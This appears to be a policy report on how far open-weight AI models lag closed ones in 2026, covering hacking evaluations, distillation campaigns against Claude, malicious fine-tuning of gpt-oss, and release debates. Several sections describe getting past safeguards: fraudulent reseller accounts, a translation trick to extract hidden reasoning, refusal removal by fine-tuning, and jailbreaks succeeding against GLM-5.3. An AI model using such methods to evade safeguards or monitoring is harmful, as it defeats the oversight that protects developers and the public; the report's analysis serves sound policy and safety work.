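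## How open-weight models catch up, and how far behind they are

Chinese developers have published strong models despite the chip controls. Critics of release rules see this as support for their second premise, that someone else will publish whatever one developer withholds. The lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, shows how quickly that happens. Most estimates for 2026 fall between three and seven months, and they depend a good deal on what the testers measured.

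### A British test of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The study compares the hacking ability of two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of older closed models.

The first test had 70 short tasks, including finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, breaking codes and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks suited someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 needed one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude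 Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model attempted it ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. This put it level with Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even at release. The study's overall lag of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek was further behind on this test.

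AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. It treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. AISI also can't tell from them whether a model stalled on one hard step or couldn't sustain a long plan. The testers did not adapt their tools to get the most out of the open models, so they probably underestimated those models slightly. They warn against applying the result to other abilities.

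The study also doesn't show how long open models will take to match the newest closed ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A four-month lag behind February's closed models doesn't mean open models will match April's by August.

The open models were cheaper to run. At list prices, a full-length simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore attempt one of these short tasks about 45 times with V4-Pro for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5. Someone who can check the results and try again may make up for some of the lag with extra attempts.

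### Kimi K3 on the same attack

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published preliminary results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released its weights. On the 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

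K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, so its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate were 10 per cent, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But a real company might notice the failed attempts, whereas the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The network also had deliberate weaknesses, and the testers gave the model its first foothold.

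K3 was much further behind on the hardest part of writing an exploit. The agencies tested models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, and K3 scored 32 per cent overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent. But K3 never ran code of the attacker's choice on the target machine, which the best closed models did for about 20 of the flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern, with K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but unable to solve anything in the hardest set.

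### Measures of general ability

Epoch AI estimates the lag with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in their earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025.

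The researchers' definition of "clearly better" favours open models. They recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, while Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The uncertainty range for K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, so the two could plausibly have been equal. If the researchers had required a strictly higher score, the lag would have been six months.

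Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low for two other reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. And closed developers do not always release their best models, so the index leaves some of them out.

Other estimates use different tests and models:

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
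| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Index of general ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Index of general ability | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
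| Epoch AI | Judging photos of furniture assembly | Open models, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Index of general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | About 3 months |

The estimates for GLM-5.2 alone range from 3.4 months to almost seven. A difference of two or three months between studies may therefore come from the tests used, so it is hard to say whether open models are catching up. AISI found a narrowing gap in hacking, but Epoch AI's general index showed a slightly wider one. Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking was close to the top of AISI's range. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, put the general lag at four to eight months.

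These estimates compare the best models, and the best open ones are often too large for a personal computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year. A capability may therefore reach cloud customers a few months after it first appears in a closed model, and home users some months after that.

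### What a few months amount to

METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, a model can complete half the time. On its largely software tasks, that length doubles about every 3.6 months. If open models follow the same path with a lag of L months, closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

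2^(L/3.6)

The best closed model can do tasks 2.2 times as long as an open model can if the lag is four months, and 3.8 times as long if it is seven. If the closed model succeeded at 20-hour tasks half the time, an open one would do the same at tasks of about five to nine hours. These figures are only an illustration, because they combine AISI's figure for the lag in hacking with METR's growth rate for a different set of tasks.

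*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* found that the length of hacking tasks AI models could handle doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. GLM-5, an open-weight model, was 5.7 months behind the frontier, so it could handle tasks about half as long. A larger token budget made more difference than that. GPT-5.3-Codex's task length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers gave it 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed. Users of an open model could sometimes make up the lag by spending more on inference, although users of a closed model can spend more too.

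### How distillation works

Distillation can shorten the lag because a developer learns from a finished model instead of working everything out again. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026) contrasts the original technique, which Geoffrey Hinton described in 2015, with what a rival can do through an API.

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model might give "Canberra" 95 per cent and "Sydney" 3 per cent. In the original kind of distillation, a developer runs a strong model, the teacher, on a large amount of text and records its probabilities. A smaller model, the student, then predicts the same tokens, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

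loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every token the models can use. From one example, the student learns that Canberra is the most likely answer, that Sydney is a plausible mistake, and that thousands of other words make no sense there.

A rival using a closed model through an API generally gets only the text, not the teacher's probabilities, so it can't see that Sydney came second. In the formula, p(v) becomes 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for all others, and the loss becomes −log q(token written). Each example carries less information, so the rival needs more of them. The method is then ordinary fine-tuning on text that a better model wrote.

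To copy a skill such as fixing software, the rival sends programming problems to the teacher model, keeps the answers that work, and fine-tunes its own model on them. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful because the student model can learn the steps as well as the result.

The teacher can also write practice problems or mark the student's attempts. The student then learns by trial and error, with a reward for each success. It doesn't have to imitate the teacher's answers, so it could in principle become better than the teacher at tasks where a computer can check the result.

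### The campaigns Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories collected 16 million exchanges from Claude through fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected more than 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. All three concentrated on Claude's strongest skills, mainly reasoning, programming and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and asked it to write out the reasoning behind a finished response.

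Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

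Later campaigns were larger. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June 2026. In September, Anthropic described five campaigns totaling almost 200 million exchanges (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*). It attributed 151 million of these, from May to July, to Alibaba. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, but the distillers found ways to get the full text, in one case by asking Claude to translate its working memory into Japanese.

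The counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Some of the increase may also reflect better detection.

### The allegation about Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 through distillation. Stout reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions within hours. The administration did not condemn open weights or distillation in general, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation.

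China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation, arguing that the United States has no evidence, that many American companies have themselves distilled Chinese models, and that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them (CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" but would not confirm that Moonshot had used distillation to make it.

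The ministry's argument about timing is partly persuasive. Fable 5 was in a public ranking by 17 June, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had access to Fable 5 much earlier, it could hardly have used the model's answers throughout pre-training, but it could have used them in the shorter training that follows. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which shows that a company can start collecting answers quickly.

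### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei argued that distillation cannot make Chinese models equal to American ones but can bring them within a few months of them. Just Security also says it is clear that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, but only the accused companies could do that.

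The amount of copied text is small next to a full training run. Even if Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would total 34 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. But a small amount of good data can matter a great deal in later training, as fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples has shown.

The amount of copying also doesn't match how the companies rank. DeepSeek is one of China's leading developers, but it accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February. However, Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also got around OpenAI's restrictions.

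Better training methods could account for much of the catch-up. By the formula for a chip shortage, a developer with 7 per cent of the leader's computing power would be about eight months behind without any distillation. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, which is only one to four months shorter. But the formula's result ranges from six to 14 months, depending on how fast methods improve, so distillation may have contributed nothing or a good deal.

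If distillation explained most of the catch-up, open models should be closest to closed ones in the skills that distillers targeted. Epoch AI's estimates partly fit this, because the lag was longer for furniture assembly than for general ability. But furniture assembly relies on vision, which Moonshot had also targeted. And CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leaders in hacking than overall, even though closed models often refuse to answer questions about hacking.

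Models with restricted access may provide better evidence of how much distillation matters. Anthropic at first restricted access to Mythos Preview, so rivals had far fewer chances to copy its answers. If open models take much longer to match Mythos than they took to match generally available models, distillation probably matters a lot. Three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, K3 had not matched the best closed models at writing exploits, but three months is within the usual lag.

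Distillation probably shortens the lag by some months for companies that can already train a large model, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they can train one.

### Whether controls on distillation could lengthen the lag

An API owner can check who its customers are before selling them access. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the account types distillers had used most often. A reseller can still open accounts under other names, and stricter checks make it harder for honest customers to sign up.

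Detection depends on finding patterns across many accounts. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges came to about 1,150 per account, or roughly 13 a day if spread evenly over three months, which a programmer could easily send. Anthropic looks for thousands of similar requests that target the same skill, and shares what it finds with other laboratories and cloud companies.

Faster bans would force laboratories to use more accounts. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of several thousand each. If Anthropic had closed every account after 100 exchanges, Moonshot would have needed 34,000 accounts. That is a serious obstacle, though the largest reseller network already had more than 20,000. Blocking most of the traffic may not be enough either. If Anthropic had stopped 90 per cent of the 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba, about 15 million would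 still have got through, nearly as many as all three laboratories collected in the campaigns it disclosed in February.

A developer can also make each answer less useful for training, for example by hiding the model's reasoning. This may lengthen the lag more than bans do, because it also affects distillation that the developer doesn't detect. But distillers can sometimes recover what the developer hides, as they did with the translation trick. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to check how a model reached its answer.

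Governments can add penalties, but existing rules are poorly suited to the problem. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Bessent mentioned the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to a named business. Stout points out that a listing would not stop Americans from downloading a listed company's public models, and that banning the files under emergency economic powers would conflict with an exemption for informational materials.

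A listing could still hurt Moonshot by cutting it off from American suppliers. Sanctions that also barred payments would threaten its income from its hosted service. How much these penalties would deter distillation depends on whether the company expects the government to detect it and prove who did it. Moonshot might also decide that a better model was worth the penalty, especially if most of its customers were outside the United States.

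All these measures work only while the teacher model is closed. Once Moonshot publishes a model that has learned from Claude, other developers can download it, run it on their own machines and train on its answers without opening an account. To keep open models in general further behind, the controls would have to slow every developer that could make and publish the first good copy.

### Using the lag to prepare

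The lag gives defenders time to act before anyone can run a similar model without the developer's safeguards. They can use the closed model to find and fix flaws in their own software, then get the repairs installed. AISI calls the 4 to 7 months it found a short window, and notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences.

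How much a longer lag helps depends on how fast defenders work. If organisations take m months on average to put a protection in place, and their waiting times follow the same pattern as in Commey's model, the share protected after a lag of L months is

1 − e^(−L/m)

If organisations take six months on average to protect themselves, 49 per cent are protected after a four-month lag and 69 per cent after seven months. If they take two years, as hospitals with old equipment might, the figures are 15 and 25 per cent. Three extra months would help quick organisations more than slow ones. Defenders also lose part of the lag if they have to wait for access to the closed model.

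Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that open models also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 did after the break-in at his company. He says systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, who opposes open release of dangerous capabilities, thinks this is overstated. He says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can start using a new model immediately.

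Fixes can also give attackers new information. Firefox's developers publish code fixes before the finished update reaches users, and a fix can reveal where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A long lag would not protect users here, because an open model months behind can already exploit the fix. Software companies would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and getting it installed.

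Biological threats could take much longer to prepare for. Amodei warns that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take several years even in the best case. If so, a lag of 4 to 7 months would leave time for only the beginning of that work, and governments would need to start before any model, open or closed, could help make such a weapon.

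## How developers decide whether to release weights

A closed model's lead ends when some developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model, so how long the lead lasts depends largely on how developers decide whether to publish. They decide after testing the finished model. A company that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it can't take them back after that.

This makes testing before release especially valuable. Suppose a developer expects 10 units of benefit from publishing a model, but sees an 8 per cent chance that the model will do 100 units of harm. Publishing at once has an expected gain of 2 units. If a test costing 1 unit would catch three-quarters of dangerous models and never reject a safe one, testing first would raise the expected gain to 6.4 units. The developer of a closed model needs the test less, because it can watch for early signs of harm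 and switch the model off.

Real tests are less conclusive. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said that even extensive testing could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could at least monitor how people used that model after release, whereas a developer that publishes weights faces the same uncertainty and can't monitor use.

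### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version of the model they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train a finished one much further.

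The team first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which cut refusals to almost zero and left its other abilities intact. For biology, the team gave it a web browser and trained it on expert questions and on laboratory protocols containing mistakes that another model had inserted. For hacking, the team trained it on 264 competition challenges with standard attack tools.

They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what gpt-oss would add to the capabilities these models already made available. They also compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below the "High" risk level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

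On written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the maliciously trained version beat the experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. The maliciously trained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

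The hacking training barely improved the model's performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and it mostly failed them because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too early. Every version scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. That many attempts might be feasible for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but probably not for one trying to stay hidden in a live network.

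The team concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models without significantly advancing them, and OpenAI released the weights. The team probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because it compared a maliciously trained gpt-oss with open models that had no such training. But it may have underestimated the worst case, because its training sets were small, its tools were simple, and it did not try training gpt-oss on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pre-training.

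Some people thought OpenAI was too cautious. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. If every developer did this, open models would always trail closed ones by design. The essay warns that keeping the best models behind paywalls could create "digital feudalism".

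### Judging a model by its most capable user

The score of zero on the weapons questions measured the model's refusals, which a downloader can remove. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, now recommend that all developers of leading open-weight models test for the worst case. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do with fine-tuning.

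Few people have those resources, but Tse and colleagues point out that everyone else can download a model once one professional team has modified and posted it. A developer that assumed most users were amateurs would therefore underestimate what amateurs could soon do. Size still limits who can use the largest models to some extent, since most people could not run Kimi K3 even after someone else had modified it.

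Tse and colleagues also want a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones. A company that screens requests and bans abusers might safely host a model that is good at hacking, but the same model could be too dangerous to publish. The limit also depends on how well society can cope, for example whether companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences. This standard is difficult to apply to open models, because people in the least prepared countries can download them on the same day as everyone else.

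### Marginal risk and how it adds up

Developers often justify a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues set out this approach for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). In its simplest form,

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored lower on Moonshot's exploit test than a DeepSeek model that anyone could already download. On that measure alone, releasing Kimi added little or no risk. A developer that ignored existing models might withhold a model whose release would do no additional harm, and users would lose its benefits without any gain in safety.

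Whether a release appears to add risk depends on which models the developer assumes attackers can already use. Closed models can do more than open ones, and skilled attackers often get past closed models' safeguards. If a developer treats everything a closed model can do as available to attackers, almost no open release adds risk, but if it counts only open models, each one that surpasses the previous best adds some. OpenAI made both comparisons for gpt-oss, but its closed-model comparison used o3 with refusals removed, which shows the most an attacker could get from o3, and most attackers would get less.

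The test also allows small increases to add up. Suppose a developer may publish a model if it is at most 5 per cent more capable than the best open one. After ten such releases, the best open model is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times as capable as the first, an increase of 63 per cent, though no single release added more than 5 per cent. After fifteen releases it is more than twice as capable. The releases can come from different companies, each of which can truthfully say that it added almost nothing.

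An increase of 5 per cent is also hard to detect. If the best open model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 5 per cent better solves 52.5 per cent of them. A tester would need about 6,300 independent tasks for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Wallace and colleagues report margins of error of several percentage points on some of their tests.

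They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well, because a series of small increases could otherwise bring open models to a high or critical level of risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated increase calls for a different limit. A fixed limit would stop this gradual increase if every leading developer kept to it. But once one of them publishes a model above the limit, the others have a strong argument that holding back weaker models no longer protects anyone.

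### Staged and tiered release

In a staged release, a developer gradually widens access to one model, for example by starting with security partners, then adding customers of a hosted service, and finally publishing the weights. In a tiered system, the developer decides how openly to release each model based on its measured risk. Özcan and colleagues proposed a tiered system in July 2025, when developers had no common standard for deciding which models were safe to publish.

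Tse and colleagues combine the two approaches. They propose that developers publish a model in full if the risk would stay acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. Developers would release a riskier model in stages or restrict it to approved users, and they would withhold a model that crossed a "red line" until they had reassessed it. The red lines include unacceptable dangers from cyberattacks and biological weapons.

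Letting approved users download the weights is much riskier than letting them use a hosted model. Meta tried limited downloads with LLaMA in 2023, and the weights were public within a week. A developer that wants to be able to stop a release has to keep the weights on its own computers until the last stage.

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that selected security partners would test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings and that it would release the weights in about two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed weights for safety reasons before. Concordia later wrote its framework with Z.ai and used this release as an example, so it isn't a disinterested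 source.

Two weeks gives the public little time to prepare. If organisations take six months on average to put a protection in place, the lag formula gives about 7 per cent with it in place after two weeks. The delay is more useful as a last chance for partners to find a reason not to publish, provided the developer is willing to act on what they find.

Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the model's most sensitive hacking functions. It could enforce this on its own service, but not on copies of the weights, which it published under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models.

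According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review found that many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts closed and is opened as evidence of its safety grows. They could still disagree about how much evidence is enough for the last stage.

### The July letter and Anthropic's refusal

In July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models, Nvidia organised a letter defending open weights. The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signers at first, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. OpenAI and Google joined within days. Microsoft's later copy of the letter (2026) lists more than 200 signers, including Amazon.

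The signers accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of the weights once they are released. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find flaws a single company would miss. They also think relying on a few closed models is dangerous, because a break-in or failure at one company could affect everyone. They want safeguards tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but because nobody can recall a released model, waiting for a demonstrated harm could mean acting too late.

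Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Axios notes that OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, depend on selling closed models. Signing did not commit either of them to publish its best model. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open models whose hacking skills are close to the best.

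Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's refusal in a company statement three days after the letter came out. He says that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be criminals. He worries most about an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI, perhaps in secret, a danger that is the same whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

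Amodei proposes three measures instead. The first is to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling, which would also slow developers that American law can't reach. The second is to crack down on large-scale distillation. The third is to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. He says the tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons out of self-interest.

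Amodei doubts the signers' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a defence could take years to develop and distribute. The signers mostly have cybersecurity in mind, where a company with skilled staff can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Amodei would use tests before release to settle the question for each model. Such tests can measure a model's capabilities, but they can't easily show whether hospitals will install a fix for a flaw before criminals exploit it.

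### Whether compulsory tests would amount to a ban

Critics did not accept that Anthropic's measures would not affect open models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes those models good. Masnick sees distillation as learning from other people's work, as Anthropic did from books, and expects restrictions to push the world towards building on non-American tools. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that some people have proposed policies that might make open weights impossible, an outcome they regard as collateral damage.

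Compulsory tests that applied the same limit to open and closed models would look neutral but could favour closed developers such as Anthropic. A closed developer could count its filters and account bans towards passing, but an open developer could not, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. An open model could therefore fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes.

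How often a limit would block the release of open weights depends on the subject and on how the limit is set. An open developer might pass in biology by filtering its training data or withholding a module, but hacking overlaps so much with programming that a strict limit on hacking ability would prevent the release of the best open programming models. A limit on marginal risk would be much looser, letting developers publish any model no more dangerous than GLM-5.3. The critics are therefore right about a strict absolute limit on hacking, but Amodei's statement doesn't specify where the limit should be.

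### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

On 29 September 2026, about a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Anthropic reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own almost as well as Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos five months earlier so that trusted defenders could get ahead of attackers. Those defenders had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

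*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos. If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about half the time. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent and Mythos in 6 per cent. The previous GLM model and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

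In another trial, a researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Five months is within the usual lag for open models, so restricting Mythos does not seem to have slowed Z.ai much. This is weak evidence that distillation isn't essential for catching up. But Z.ai might have learned from other models, such as Claude Fable 5, which was available to the public by June.

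Fasano and colleagues object more to GLM-5.3's lack of effective safeguards than to its hacking skills. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Vonk, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether would cost about $1,200. Better refusals would have stopped some casual users but not anyone prepared to pay that much. Only withholding the weights or weakening the model's hacking skills would have done more.

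Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open models are dangerous. But in a separate assessment on 17 September, CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Fasano and colleagues also accept that the model can help defenders.

Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's reply of 6 October, which pointed out that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of a publicly linked attack does count against predictions of immediate disaster. However, an attacker running a private copy leaves no account records, so investigators might not find out which model was involved. Criminals may also need more than a month to turn a new tool into a large operation.

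### Whether open weights discourage investment

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser now at OpenAI, objects to open weights on economic grounds and calls them "inherently decelerationist". *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) summarises Ball's argument that open models speed up the adoption of AI but give companies less reason to pay for the next expensive training run.

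The argument depends on how long developers can charge a high price for a new model. Willison (2026) quotes a June post in which Ball says that developers have only a few months after release to make their money, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball was criticising government delays to closed models, but a free equivalent would shorten that period too. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns an extra $200 million a month until an open model matches it. If that takes seven months, the developer makes $400 million, but if it takes four, the developer loses $200 million and might not pay for a successor.

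Stout replies that cheap substitutes don't necessarily deter investment. Linux copied many functions of Windows and macOS, and companies then built Android and much of the cloud-computing business on it. Similarly, a company that sells chips, cloud services or applications may pay for an open model because the model brings in customers. Stout also argues that if customers switch to open models, closed ones were not worth their price. According to Stout, Ball can't claim both that the best models remain valuable and that free ones will end investment in them.

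Ball could claim both without contradiction, because a new model may be very valuable to society and still lose money if others can match it before the developer has recovered its costs. Patents exist to address the same problem. Linux is an imperfect comparison, because nobody had to spend a billion dollars at once on each new version.

So far, investment has continued. Axios reported in July 2026 that business customers were still paying Anthropic's premium prices, and investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Closed developers can keep charging more as long as customers want the best model available. If Ball turns out to be right, open models would probably improve more slowly too, because their developers learn from closed models.

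### What developers have published about their models

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss remains unusual. Other developers have published much less about what a hostile user could do with their weights.

| Developer | Open-weight model | What the developer published about dangerous uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Biology and hacking scores after deliberate retraining for both |
| Meta | Llama 4, 2025 | No public assessment against its own safety framework |
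| Mistral | Models up to July 2025 | A framework for screening users' requests, without further tests of capability |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Scores on two hacking tests |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Exploit scores for the released model and for a version that kept the hacking material |

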